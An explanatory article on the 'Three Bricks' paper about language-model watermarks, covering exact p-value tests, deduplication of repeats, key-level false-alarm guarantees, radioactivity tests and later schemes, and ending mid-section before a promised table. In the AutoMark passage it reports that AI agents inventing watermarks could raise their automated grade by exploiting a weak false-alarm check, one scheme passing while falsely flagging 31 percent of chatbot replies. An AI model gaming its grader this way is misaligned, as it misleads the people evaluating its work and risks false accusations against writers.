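# Three Bricks: exact statistical tests and multi-bit messages for language model watermarks

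## The two watermarks and the usual way of detecting them

A language model watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's text that is too faint for readers to notice but that anyone with the secret key can detect. The operator adds it as the model writes, by slightly altering the random choice of each word. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) is a short paper about how far one can trust the test for such a pattern. Its authors are Pierre Fernandez, Antoine Chaffin, Karim Tit, Vivien Chappelier and Teddy Furon, of the French research institute Inria in Rennes, the watermarking company Imatag and Meta's AI laboratory FAIR. They posted it in July 2023, and it won the Best Student Paper award at the IEEE International Workshop on Information Forensics and Security (WIFS).

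The "bricks" are the paper's three contributions. First, it gives statistical tests that keep the false alarm rate at the level the operator chose, even below one in a million. Second, it compares two existing watermarks on standard language model benchmarks, such as question answering and programming. Third, it extends detection with a test for those who can run the model themselves and a way to hide a message, such as a user's identifier, in the text. All three build on these two watermarks, which other people had invented within the previous year.

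### How a model picks a token

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software divides the logits by a setting called the temperature, then applies the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

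Suppose the text so far is "For lunch she had", and the vocabulary contains only soup, bread and rice. If the model gives these words logits of 2.00, 1.49 and 1.08, their probabilities are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Without a watermark, soup comes next half the time. Both watermarks are applied after the model has computed the logits, so neither requires retraining.

### The greenlist watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed changing the next-token probabilities. At each step, a pseudorandom number generator assigns a share γ of the vocabulary to a greenlist, and the remaining tokens are red. The software adds a bonus δ to the logit of every green token, applies softmax and samples the next token as usual.

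In the example, let γ be one third, so that one word is green, and let δ be 2. If the green word is rice, its logit rises from 1.08 to 3.08 and its probability from 0.20 to 0.65. The bonus changes probabilities far less when one word already has a probability near 1. A probability of 0.999 falls only to 0.993 even if all the other words are green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had also considered banning red tokens, but a ban would sometimes forbid "Obama" after "Barack", which the bonus avoids.

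To test a text, the detector rebuilds the greenlist at every position and counts the green tokens. This count, the score S, should be about γT for T tokens of unwatermarked text and higher for watermarked text. The detector needs the text, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the key, but not the prompt or the model.

Averaging over all keys removes the greenlist watermark's preference for particular words, but the resulting distribution is still flatter than the model's. Fernandez and colleagues remark that the average leaves the distribution unchanged, which is not quite right. In an example with three words, soup has probability 0.88 when it is green itself, 0.17 when bread is green and 0.22 when rice is. If each case is equally likely, soup's average probability falls from the model's 0.50 to 0.42, while rice's rises from 0.20 to 0.26. *An Overview of Large Language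 Models for Statisticians* (2025) accordingly lists the greenlist watermark among the biased schemes.

### The Gumbel-max watermark

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, devised the other, slightly older scheme in autumn 2022 while at OpenAI. He outlined it publicly that November in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, saying it might hinder plagiarism and mass-produced propaganda. Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype, but the company never deployed it. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, Aaronson recalled in 2026 that OpenAI's leaders worried mostly about customers leaving for a rival without a watermark. He never published a paper on the scheme, so the 2023 literature cites his slides.

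The Gumbel-max watermark keeps the model's probabilities unchanged and replaces the random draw. The pseudorandom generator gives every token in the vocabulary a secret number r between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. The table compares both schemes on the same choice.

| Next word | Model's probability p | Greenlist probability (rice green, δ = 2) | Secret number r | r^(1/p) |
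|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| bread | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| rice | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

With the greenlist watermark, the software still draws the word at random, but rice is now the most likely. The Gumbel-max watermark removes the random draw, and the software picks bread. The exponent lowers the scores of unlikely words more, so rice scores below soup despite having a larger secret number. Rice would have needed a secret number above 0.93 to be picked.

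A short proof shows that this rule gives soup its 50 percent chance. The word with the largest r^(1/p) also has the smallest −ln(r)/p. If r is uniform between 0 and 1, then −ln(r) behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at a constant rate of 1, and dividing by p changes the rate to p. So the three words are like alarm clocks that ring at random with rates 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the software picks whichever rings first. The chance that a given clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates here are probabilities that sum to 1, so soup's chance is 0.50. Aaronson's slides contained no proofs, and Fernandez and colleagues supplied this one in an appendix. Fu (2024), in *Theory Proofs for Aaronson's LLM Water Mark Method*, points out that the rule is essentially the Gumbel-max trick, a known sampling method, which explains the name.

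A watermark with this property is distortion-free, meaning that each next token keeps the probability the model gave it, on average over the secret numbers. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) calls this single-token non-distortion and ranks it as the weakest of several definitions. The stronger ones apply the same requirement to whole texts, or to many texts taken together. The difference matters if the same secret numbers come up twice in one text, because the two choices are then no longer independent.

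For detection, the scheme adds up −ln(1 − r) over the tokens in the text. In text written without the key, the secret numbers r are uniformly distributed, so each token contributes 1 on average. The watermark favours tokens with r close to 1, which contribute more; bread, at 0.90, adds 2.30. The average contribution depends on entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. From the derivation in the appendix, a chosen token that had probability one quarter contributes 2.08 on average, one with probability one half contributes 1.5, and a token that was certain contributes 1, the same as in unwatermarked text. The greenlist watermark also depends on entropy, since a bonus can hardly change the choice when one token already has nearly all the probability.

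### The master key and the watermark window

Both schemes need new pseudorandom numbers at each token, and the detector must be able to regenerate them. Using the same numbers throughout would bias all of the model's writing towards the same words and make the secret easier to work out. Deriving them from each token's position would vary them, but if someone deleted a sentence, the detector would use the wrong numbers for every token after the deletion.

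The common solution is to hash the h preceding tokens, called the watermark window, together with a secret master key. A hash function turns its input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. This number seeds the generator that produces the greenlist or the secret numbers r. The detector moves along the text and repeats the calculation, so it can score a token correctly if that token and the h tokens before it are intact, even if the passage has been moved.

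A watermark survives editing better when its window is short. Replacing one token in the middle of a text affects that token's score and the scores of the next h tokens, whose windows contained it, so two scores are affected at h = 1 and five at h = 4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that with h = 5 and half the vocabulary green, one edit turns 2.5 later tokens red on average, and they suggested a width of 2 or 3 for this plain hashing rule. Edits do the least harm at h = 0, where there is no window, but then one fixed key is used for everything.

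But short windows also repeat more often. At h = 1, the token "Barack" always leads to the same greenlist. If "Obama" is on that list, every repetition of "Barack Obama" adds a point to the score, whether a person or a model wrote the text. Short windows are also easier to attack, because an attacker can gradually reconstruct a common word's greenlist by observing which tokens tend to follow it. To tabulate every list by brute force, an attacker would have to submit a number of tokens equal to the vocabulary size raised to the power 1 + h, which is conceivable at h = 1 but infeasible when h is much larger.

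### The Z-test

Detection is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the text does not carry this watermark, whether a person or an unmarked model wrote it. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a score at least as high as the one observed. The detector flags a text if its p-value falls below a threshold chosen by the operator.

A detector's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unwatermarked texts it flags, which should equal the threshold if the p-values are right. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of watermarked texts it flags. A TPR means little without the FPR, because a detector that flags every text has a TPR of 100%.

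To turn a score into a p-value one has to know how scores vary in unwatermarked text. Before *Three Bricks*, detectors for both watermarks relied on an approximation, the Z-test:

Z = (S/T − μ₀) / (σ₀/√T)

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of one token's contribution under the null hypothesis. For the greenlist watermark they are γ and √(γ(1 − γ)), and for the Gumbel-max watermark both are 1. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent contributions roughly follows a normal distribution, so the test uses 1 − Φ(Z) as the p-value, where Φ(Z) is the area under the standard normal curve up to Z. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used Z > 4 as their threshold, which corresponds to about three false alarms per 100,000 unwatermarked texts.

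Their opening example is a watermarked passage of 36 tokens with γ = 0.25. Unwatermarked text of that length would contain 9 green tokens on average, and this passage contains 28. They report a Z of 7.4 and a p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The passage is watermarked beyond reasonable doubt, but the correct p-value is several hundred times larger. If each token independently has a one-in-four chance of being green, the exact probability of 28 or more green tokens among 36 is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

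### Why false alarms matter

An error of that size is harmless when the text really is watermarked, but it matters for unmarked texts near the threshold, because their writers could be wrongly accused. Fernandez and colleagues give the examples of a student accused of cheating in an exam and a user accused of producing fake news, and they observe that earlier work had concentrated on catching watermarked text. A watermark test ought to be safer than a detector that looks for a machine-like style. Dathathri and colleagues note that such detectors may flag non-native speakers more often. In a watermark test the randomness comes from the key, so the false alarm rate should in principle be calculable in advance for any writer. A test that miscalculates the rate loses much of this advantage.

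In 2023 nobody was running such a detector on the general public, but that has changed. Google DeepMind applies its watermark, SynthID-Text, to text from the Gemini app and web experience. SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament between candidates, in which pseudorandom scores decide each match. In the published experiments, it seeds these scores from the last four tokens and a key. Dathathri and colleagues used the greenlist and Gumbel-max watermarks as baselines.

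According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the European Union has required providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable and detectable form since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, and source code is exempt. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), published on 14 August, cites the Act as the reason new Claude models carry a version of SynthID-Text. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the width of the window. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now also lists older models, back to Claude Opus 3, and says the detector is available in a private preview to groups including regulators, law enforcement, the media and educational organisations.

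Some of those organisations could accuse people, and even a correct detection can mislead them. Anthropic's watermark also appears in translations, so a student who wrote an essay and had Claude translate it would hand in marked text. Testing more texts also produces more false alarms. A university that ran 200,000 unmarked essays by honest students through a detector set to three false alarms in 100,000 should expect to flag six. If the real rate were ten times the stated one, it should expect to flag sixty, and each would have a p-value low enough to look like proof.

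## Exact p-values and the false alarms they control

### A million tests on unmarked text

The most direct way to check a detector's false alarm rate is to run it on text that cannot contain the watermark. Before *Three Bricks*, researchers had done this with only about 500 texts, too few to reveal much about false alarms rarer than one in several hundred. Fernandez and colleagues took 256 tokens from each of 100,000 Wikipedia texts in several languages and tested each sample with ten master keys. This gave a million results for each watermark at each window width h. They set the greenlist share γ to 0.25.

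The Z-test raised far more false alarms than it should have. Correct p-values on unmarked text are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so one in a hundred falls below 0.01, but too many of the Z-test's p-values were low. The mismatch shrank as the window grew, but Fernandez and colleagues estimated that reliable p-values would require a window much wider than eight tokens, which would make the watermark easily damaged by editing.

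In a million tests at a threshold of one in a million, a correct detector should raise one false alarm on average, and it has a 37 percent chance of raising none. The tests also reuse the same 100,000 texts. The experiment can therefore check rates only down to about 10⁻⁵, where the expected number of false alarms is ten. The paper's claim of valid guarantees below 10⁻⁶ rests on the mathematics of its new tests.

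### The two exact tests

If the tokens' scores are independent, the true distribution of scores in unmarked text has a simple form for both watermarks, so the Z-test's normal approximation is unnecessary.

For the greenlist watermark, each unmarked token has probability γ of being green. The number of green tokens among T then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in T tosses of a biased coin. The p-value of a score s is the total probability of s or more green tokens:

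p = Σ C(T, k) γᵏ (1 − γ)ᵀ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from s to T

C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the T tokens are green. Fernandez and colleagues write the sum as I_γ(s, T − s + 1), where I is the regularized incomplete beta function, which standard software can compute. They describe this as the probability of a score higher than s, but the formula correctly gives the probability of a score of at least s.

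Suppose a text has 20 tokens and γ is 0.25, so 5 green tokens are expected, and the detector finds 13. The exact p-value, which counts scores of 13 or more, is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Counting only scores above 13 would give 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, so including the observed score matters for short texts. The Z-test gives Z = 4.13 and a p-value of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, about a tenth of the exact value. When γ is below one half, the binomial distribution has a longer tail on the high side, which the symmetric normal curve does not capture.

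For the Gumbel-max watermark, each token contributes −ln(1 − r) to the text's score. In unmarked text, r is uniform between 0 and 1, so each contribution follows an exponential distribution with rate 1. The sum of T independent contributions follows the Gamma(T, 1) distribution, so a text with total score s has p-value Γ(T, s)/Γ(T), where Γ(T, s) is the upper incomplete gamma function.

The same value has a more intuitive form. The T-th event comes after time s exactly when fewer than T events have occurred by then, and the number of events by time s follows a Poisson distribution with mean s. So:

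p = e⁻ˢ Σ sᵏ/k!, summed over k from 0 to T − 1

If 20 tokens have a total score of 40, the exact p-value is the chance of seeing at most 19 events when 40 are expected, about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. The Z-test gives Z = 4.47 and a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is 45 times too small.

The normal approximation improves with text length. At 256 tokens, scores with a Z-test p-value of one in a million have exact p-values of about four in a million for the greenlist watermark and six in a million for Gumbel-max. This error is the same for every window width, but the mismatch in the experiment depended strongly on the width, so something else must have caused much of the mismatch. The false alarm rates were in fact still too high with the exact tests alone.

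### Repeated text

The remaining cause was repetition. As with "Barack Obama", the detector counts a single random outcome again whenever the same window and token recur.

A list of 256 tokens might contain one combination of window and token 60 times. With γ at 0.25, this combination is green under one key in four. It then adds 60 points to the score, and the other 196 tokens add about 49. A score of 109 would have an exact p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ if all 256 tokens were independent, but this list scores about that high under roughly a quarter of keys.

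Fernandez and colleagues found such cases in their data, including a Wikipedia article about *Nesothrips*, a genus of insects, in which list-formatting tokens recur many times. With h = 2, this unwatermarked text had a p-value of 10⁻²¹. The binomial test gives a p-value that low when about 136 tokens are green and 64 are expected.

Three Bricks tests two remedies, both of which make the detector skip repeats. The first scores a token only if the window before it is new to the text. The second, which is what deduplication means here, scores a token only if the combination of window and token is new. The second rule keeps more tokens and so detects more watermarked text. It also works at h = 0, where every token has the same empty window and the first rule would leave only one token to score. Two different tokens after the same window can validly be scored separately, because Gumbel-max gives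 each its own secret number. With a greenlist, their colours are very slightly dependent because the list has a fixed size, but this makes extreme counts rarer.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already described the second rule, but they did not measure its effect or use it in their later experiments. With the exact tests and this rule, the observed false alarm rates in the Wikipedia experiment matched the stated rates for every window width except h = 0, which still produced slightly too many false alarms. A likely explanation is that h = 0 uses only one greenlist per key. A common word such as "the" then has the same colour in every text tested with that key, so its colour is drawn only ten times, once for each key, however many texts the experiment includes.

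SynthID-Text also has a rule for repetition, but applies it while generating text. It records which windows have occurred in a response, and when one recurs, it draws the next token without the watermark. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, explain that this preserves the probability of the whole response. Without such a rule, Gumbel-max can choose the same token each time a window recurs, and the text can get stuck in a loop. This masking doesn't prevent false alarms, because text written by people also contains repeats, which the detector still has to skip.

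Later checks support the combination of a known distribution and deduplication. In *WaterMax*, Giboulot and Furon applied the deduplication rule when both generating and detecting text, then repeated the trial with 100,000 Wikipedia entries and ten keys. The measured false alarm rates matched the theoretical ones for every window width they tried. Sander, Chang and colleagues ran a million Wikipedia passages through their detectors and found close agreement between the two rates down to about 10⁻⁴. Both papers share an author with *Three Bricks*, so the checks are not fully independent.

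### One key instead of the average key

A correct exact test guarantees that, for any fixed text, at most a share α of all possible keys give a p-value of α or less. But an operator chooses one key and tests many texts with it, and the test does not guarantee a false alarm rate of at most α for that key. Some keys will have a rate above α and others below.

A key makes some combinations of tokens green and others red. The problem arises when the green ones happen to be common in ordinary language, because unmarked texts then tend to score too high. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025), which studies watermarking an existing text by having a model rewrite it, gives the example of a greenlist share of 0.505 where the test assumes 0.5, which makes p-values collapse towards zero on long texts.

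Among N scored tokens, the bias adds 0.005N green tokens on average. The count follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5√N, so the bias raises the score by 0.01√N standard deviations.

| Tokens scored | Drift in standard deviations | Actual false alarm rate at a stated 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.16 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 6 × 10⁻² |

The error is small for a student essay, but it would make the stated rate meaningless for a book-length document. These figures assume that the bias continues throughout the text. Deduplication makes this less likely because it counts a common combination only once per text. But the same combinations recur in other texts, so an unlucky key skews the results in the same direction each time, and testing more texts does not average the error away.

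Fernandez, Sander and colleagues respond by trying 50 keys for each tokenizer and watermark on 100 unmarked texts of 800 characters and keeping the key whose p-values are most evenly spread. They then compare stated and observed false alarm rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents, which average 715 tokens and run up to 100,000. They also avoid h = 0 because they found that it violates the test's assumptions in practice and often produces degenerate text.

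The first step is probably too small to achieve much. In an 800-character text, which has about 200 tokens, a share of 0.505 lowers the average p-value only from 0.50 to about 0.46. By chance alone, the average of 100 p-values has a standard deviation of 0.029. The reported averages for different keys have standard deviations between 0.029 and 0.044, so luck in the choice of texts explains much of the difference between keys. The check on 1.5 million documents is the better safeguard, at least for text that resembles Wikipedia.

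### Conditions for a valid detector

*AUTOMARK* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026) turns the distinction between one key and the average key into formal requirements. It does so because its system lets AI agents invent watermarks and grades them automatically, and an agent can improve its grade by exploiting a weak check on false alarms.

Their first requirement is soundness over the key, the guarantee that the exact tests are already meant to provide. For every text and every threshold α, the probability that a random key gives a p-value of at most α must be at most α. Checking a sample of human writing can't establish this. One agent's early scheme combined a watermark with a classifier that recognised machine-written style, and it passed a check on 5,000 English texts by people. But on unwatermarked chatbot replies, the classifier raised false alarms 31 percent of the time at a supposed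 rate of 1 percent. It would flag the same replies under every key, so it violates soundness over the key.

Very poor detectors can still meet this requirement. Gloaguen and colleagues describe one that uses the key to divide the vocabulary into a hundred classes and flags a text if its last token is in the first class. Averaged over keys, its false alarm rate is at most 1 percent. But if the key puts the full stop in the first class, the detector flags most human-written text.

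Three Bricks therefore adds soundness given a key, which requires that, for any source of unmarked text and any threshold α, at most a share β of keys have a false alarm rate above α. The paper sets β to 5 percent. The requirement covers any source because nobody can specify all human writing in advance, and it limits the risk of drawing a bad key for whichever source the operator faces.

To test for violations, Gloaguen and colleagues drew 1,000 keys and ran each on 20,000 unmarked texts of 512 tokens, half of them chatbot replies and half from Wikipedia in ten languages. Of three existing schemes, Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text failed, while TextSeal, the Gumbel-max variant by Sander, Chang and colleagues, passed. For SynthID-Text they used a normal approximation. For Gumbel-max they used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of the secret numbers with a uniform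 one, instead of the Gamma test, so the result does not show that the Gamma test fails.

A general correction is to multiply every p-value by 1/β, or 20 when β is 5 percent. A text's corrected p-value is then below α only if its original p-value was below α/20. By soundness over the key, the average false alarm rate across keys is now at most α/20. At most one key in twenty can therefore have a rate above α, because more such keys would raise the average above α/20. In the last-token example, a flagged text's p-value rises from 0.01 to 0.20, which is too high to count as evidence.

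The factor of 20 lowered the share of watermarked texts detected after paraphrasing by an average of 16.3 percentage points compared with the smallest multiplier that passed the tests. Of the 52 schemes that agents submitted, 23 would have failed without a multiplier, but a factor of 1.08 or less was enough for 22 of those 23. An exact test is prone to such slight failures because its false alarm rate, averaged over keys, equals α. Unless all keys behave identically, some keys must have a rate above α.

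For most operators, a large check of the key they actually use seems more sensible. A factor of 20 makes sense when the text is unlike anything available for such a check, or when a false accusation would be very harmful.

### Detecting a model trained on watermarked text

The binomial test can also provide evidence about what a model was trained on. Developers often train models on text written by other models, sometimes without permission. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed that a watermark in such text leaves a faint trace, which they call radioactivity, in the new model.

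A developer who suspects that a rival trained on its watermarked output can test this if it can run the rival's model. The developer feeds watermarked text into the model and records which token it predicts at each position. The preceding tokens in the text determine a greenlist for each position, and the score is the number of predictions that are green. A model that has never trained on text with this watermark should predict green tokens at the rate expected by chance, so the score follows the binomial distribution, as in ordinary detection.

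The trace is weak and the test may need millions of tokens, so repetition matters even more than it does for a single document. The model also reads watermarked text during the test and may copy a green phrase from it, which introduces a new source of error. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues therefore skip repeated combinations and any that have already appeared in the text the model is reading.

They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-7B on 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, of which 5 percent carried the greenlist watermark. The p-value depended on how much of the developer's saved output the rival had used. It was typically about 10⁻⁶ if the rival had used 0.1 percent, and below 10⁻³⁰ if the rival had used 10 percent.

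The test requires the watermark to act on one token at a time, but WaterMax acts on whole passages. It generates several drafts of each passage with the model's normal sampling and keeps the one with the highest watermark score. With the ordinary greenlist watermark, the preceding tokens are chosen before the next greenlist is applied, so an innocent model's prediction is no more likely to be green than by chance. WaterMax selects the preceding tokens and the next one together. It therefore favours passages in which the natural continuation is green, and an innocent model will tend to predict that same continuation.

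Fernandez, Sander and colleagues confirmed this with about 100,000 watermarked tokens from rewritten excerpts of Dickens. The p-value should not be low for a model that was never exposed to the watermark. It was 0.93 for the greenlist watermark with ordinary sampling, and 0.76 when the software searched among several candidate continuations. For WaterMax it was 10⁻⁶, low enough to wrongly accuse a developer who had never trained on the text.

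## How often the marks are found, and what they cost the text

### Editing and the width of the window

A valid p-value limits false alarms, but the detector can still miss watermarked text. Fernandez and colleagues measured how often it finds the watermark in answers from Guanaco-7b, a chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA model. They used ten watermark keys and 1,000 prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for chatbots. A text counted as detected if its p-value was below 10⁻⁵. They then replaced each token with probability 0.3 and tested the texts again.

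The strength of the greenlist watermark depends on the bonus δ, and that of Gumbel-max on the temperature. A higher temperature makes the token probabilities more even, which gives the secret numbers more influence. The table compares the two watermarks at similar strengths, and its last column shows the share of tokens that can still carry the watermark after the attack.

| Window width h | Gumbel-max (temperature 1.0), before | After | Greenlist (δ = 3), before | After | Tokens still usable |
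|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 9% | 58% | 20% | 70% |
| 1 | 66% | 20% | 77% | 30% | 49% |
| 4 | 71% | 6% | 76% | 3% | 17% |

If an attack changes 30% of tokens at random, a token remains useful for detection only if it and the h tokens before it are all unchanged, which has probability 0.7^(h+1). The other tokens score like unmarked text and add only noise. Suppose every token in a 150-token text is green, with h = 4 and a greenlist share of one quarter. After the attack, about 25 tokens are still green because of the watermark and 31 are green by chance. The total of 56 is below the 62 that the exact test requires at a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁵. With h = 1, about 93 tokens would be green.

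This calculation assumes that edits are scattered. Changing 45 of the 150 tokens at random spoils about 125 scores at h = 4, whereas rewriting one block of 45 tokens spoils only 49.

Windows of width 0 withstand editing best but harm the text by making the model repeat itself. The detector skips the repeats, so it had about 100 tokens to score on average, against 150 at the other widths, which helps explain the lower detection rate before the attack. Fernandez and colleagues also compared answers with and without the watermark using S-BERT, a model that scores how close two texts are in meaning. The weakest greenlist setting scored about 0.63, so two ordinary answers to the same prompt would score roughly that. Gumbel-max at h = 0 scored 0.52 at temperature 1.0 and 0.44 at 1.1, and the researchers describe completions below 0.5 as unusable. The settings with wider windows in the table scored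 0.59 to 0.61.

The greenlist's apparent lead in the table is partly due to temperature, because its texts were generated at 0.8. With both schemes at 0.8 and h = 4, the detector found 43 percent of Gumbel-max texts and 44 percent of greenlist texts with δ = 2, at the same similarity score. The greenlist's maximum detection rate was still higher, at 88 percent compared with 80 percent for Gumbel-max.

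Random replacement is meant to imitate synonym swaps, but it would make the text nonsense. The experiment did not include real synonyms, paraphrasing, translation, deletion or mixing with human writing.

### Benchmark scores

Earlier studies mostly judged a watermark's effect on text quality by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Perplexity is a poor measure of whether an answer is correct, so Fernandez and colleagues ran LLaMA models of three sizes on six benchmarks, two each for factual questions, mathematics and programming. The table gives the average scores, with h = 4 for both watermarks.

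| Model | No watermark | Gumbel-max | Greenlist (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 20.5 | 20.4 | 19.1 |
| LLaMA 13B | 25.3 | 25.2 | 24.1 |
| LLaMA 30B | 32.6 | 32.6 | 32.1 |

Three Bricks concludes that watermarking did not significantly affect performance and that larger models suffered less. But the greenlist watermark lowered scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, for every model and window width. The 13B model's score fell from 28.2 to 24.5 at a window width of h = 4.

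A bigger problem is that the benchmarks used a greenlist bonus of only 1, so they do not show that a detectable greenlist watermark is harmless. At that strength, the detector found the watermark in at most 2 percent of texts in the robustness experiment. The benchmark runs also used greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit. A bonus of 1 then changes the choice only if some green token has at least 37 percent of the leading red token's probability. A bonus of 3 lowers that threshold to 5 percent.

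The Gumbel-max scores may be uninformative for a similar reason. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the 7B and 13B models each scored exactly the same without a watermark as with one, at all seven window widths. That would be surprising if different secret numbers were changing the answers. The paper gives no temperature for these runs, and decoding may have been nearly deterministic, in which case the watermark could hardly have changed the text.

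TextSeal, published in May 2026, has had a stronger evaluation. Sander, Chang and colleagues ran Qwen 3.5-27B on twelve benchmarks. At temperature 0.6, the model averaged 70.6 both with and without the watermark. At temperature 1.0, it averaged 69.1 with the watermark and 69.3 without. Its HumanEval score at the lower temperature fell from 97.0 to 93.3 with the watermark. All the answers that failed only with the watermark had omitted a line importing a Python type.

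They also had three annotators compare each of 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages. A majority of the three preferred the watermarked answer in 643 pairs and the unmarked one in 620, and the rest were ties. On questions from the same collections, the detector found 63.3 percent of watermarked answers at a false positive rate of 10⁻³, so this watermark was strong enough to detect, unlike the greenlist in the 2023 benchmarks.

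### Variety between answers

Even a distortion-free watermark can make answers less varied. With Gumbel-max, the prompt and the key fully determine the answer, so a user who asks the same question again gets the same text. TextSeal avoids this by choosing at random between two keys for each token, using the second key one time in ten by default. The text doesn't show which key produced a token, so the detector computes scores for both keys and takes a weighted average.

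Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) explain in *TextSeal2* why this average wastes evidence. When both keys are equally likely, only one of the two scores carries the watermark. Averaging halves the signal but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2.

Their new scheme, published in October, merges the keys using a method that AutoMark's AI agents had devised. It converts a token's two secret numbers into normally distributed values g₁ and g₂, then mixes them with fresh random noise η:

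z = ρ(g₁ + g₂)/√2 + √(1 − ρ²) η

The software converts z back into a number between 0 and 1 and applies the usual Gumbel-max rule. At ρ = 1 the keys determine every choice, and at ρ = 0 there is no watermark. The detector scores the combined value (g₁ + g₂)/√2 directly, so it no longer needs to average.

At a false positive rate of 10⁻³ and equal variety, TextSeal2 detected 91 percent of 200-token answers from Qwen3.5-9B, while TextSeal detected 81 percent. SynthID-Text and textGrain, the watermark OpenAI now deploys, both detected 89 percent, which is within the margin of error of TextSeal2's result. OpenAI has not released textGrain's code, so Sander and colleagues tested their own reimplementation.

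The differences are larger with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together, keeps some and supplies the next token itself. In these experiments the large model supplied 37 percent of the text, and earlier schemes drew most of these tokens with a different key. In the alarm-clock description of Gumbel-max, when one clock rings, the time left on the others is as random as it was at the start. TextSeal2 can therefore use the same secret numbers to choose the large model's token too. TextSeal2's mark was found in 89 percent of answers, TextSeal's in 71 percent and SynthID-Text's in 50 percent. OpenAI's own method for textGrain reached 84 percent but produced 5 percent fewer tokens per round.

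### Detectors that consult the model

An operator who can run both the detector and the model can check how much freedom the model had in choosing each token. Fernandez and colleagues used the Neyman–Pearson lemma to derive the best test for Gumbel-max that takes this into account. By this lemma, the most powerful test at a given false positive rate compares how probable the evidence is with and without the watermark.

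The secret number r is uniform in unmarked text, but if the watermark chose a token with probability p, r has density (1/p)r^(1/p − 1). The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, without the part that does not depend on r, gives the score:

S = Σ (1/p − 1) ln r

The weight 1/p − 1 is 0 for a token that was certain, 1 for a token with probability 0.5, and 99 for a token with probability 0.01.

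The paper states that this score has no closed formula for its p-value. Sander, Chang and colleagues note that sums of this type do have one, but computers cannot evaluate it reliably. Fernandez and colleagues instead used a Chernoff bound, an upper limit on the p-value. For an observed score s and any positive number c,

p-value ≤ e^(−cs) Π λ/(λ + c), where λ = p/(1 − p) for each token

The detector uses the c that gives the smallest upper bound on the p-value. The true p-value cannot exceed this bound, so using the bound does not create extra false alarms.

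This test gave extremely low p-values on unedited watermarked text, but after any editing they were at least as high as the standard test's. The weights help explain why. An intact token lowers S by less than 1 on average, however improbable it was. If an editor inserts a random token that the model considers a one-in-10,000 choice, S falls by nearly 10,000 on average, which outweighs the evidence from the rest of the text. Editing also changes the context from which the model calculates the other probabilities. Fernandez and colleagues tried removing the weights, but the resulting score was worse at detecting the watermark than the standard one.

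TextSeal weights each token's standard score by a number between 0.1 and 1 that rises with the entropy at that position, which a second model estimates. The weights do not depend on the key, so poor estimates weaken detection without invalidating the test. The detector approximates the weighted sum with a Gamma distribution that has the same mean and variance. In one comparison, the median p-value fell from about 10⁻⁴·⁸ without weights to 10⁻⁶·² when a compressed model with 0.8 billion parameters estimated the entropy. The full 27-billion-parameter model lowered it to 10⁻⁸·² but needed 50 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.4.

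The December 2025 study of watermarking by rewriting found only modest gains from a cruder method, which ignores tokens below an entropy threshold. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues estimated entropy from the rewritten text alone, because a detector would not have the original. The rewriting model did have the original, which limited its choice of words, so the estimates may have overstated the entropy of many tokens.

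AutoMark's agents returned to using the probabilities of individual tokens. One of their detectors takes the observed token and up to eight likely alternatives, and checks whether the secret numbers would have made the observed token win. It can also give surprising tokens more weight, up to 3.5 times the minimum. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, using the model in detection helped even after the text had been edited. For ConcordMark, one of the agents' schemes, it raised detection of paraphrased text from 75 to 82 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

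### Robustness of newer schemes

Gloaguen and colleagues compared two of the agents' schemes with three earlier ones on prompts the agents had not used. They used a false positive rate of 1 percent, a thousand times the 10⁻⁵ used in the 2023 experiment. The table shows the results for English answers of 200 to 300 tokens from Llama-3.1-8B, taking the worst of five keys. The last column shows how much the watermark changed the overlap between answers to the same prompt, so lower is better.

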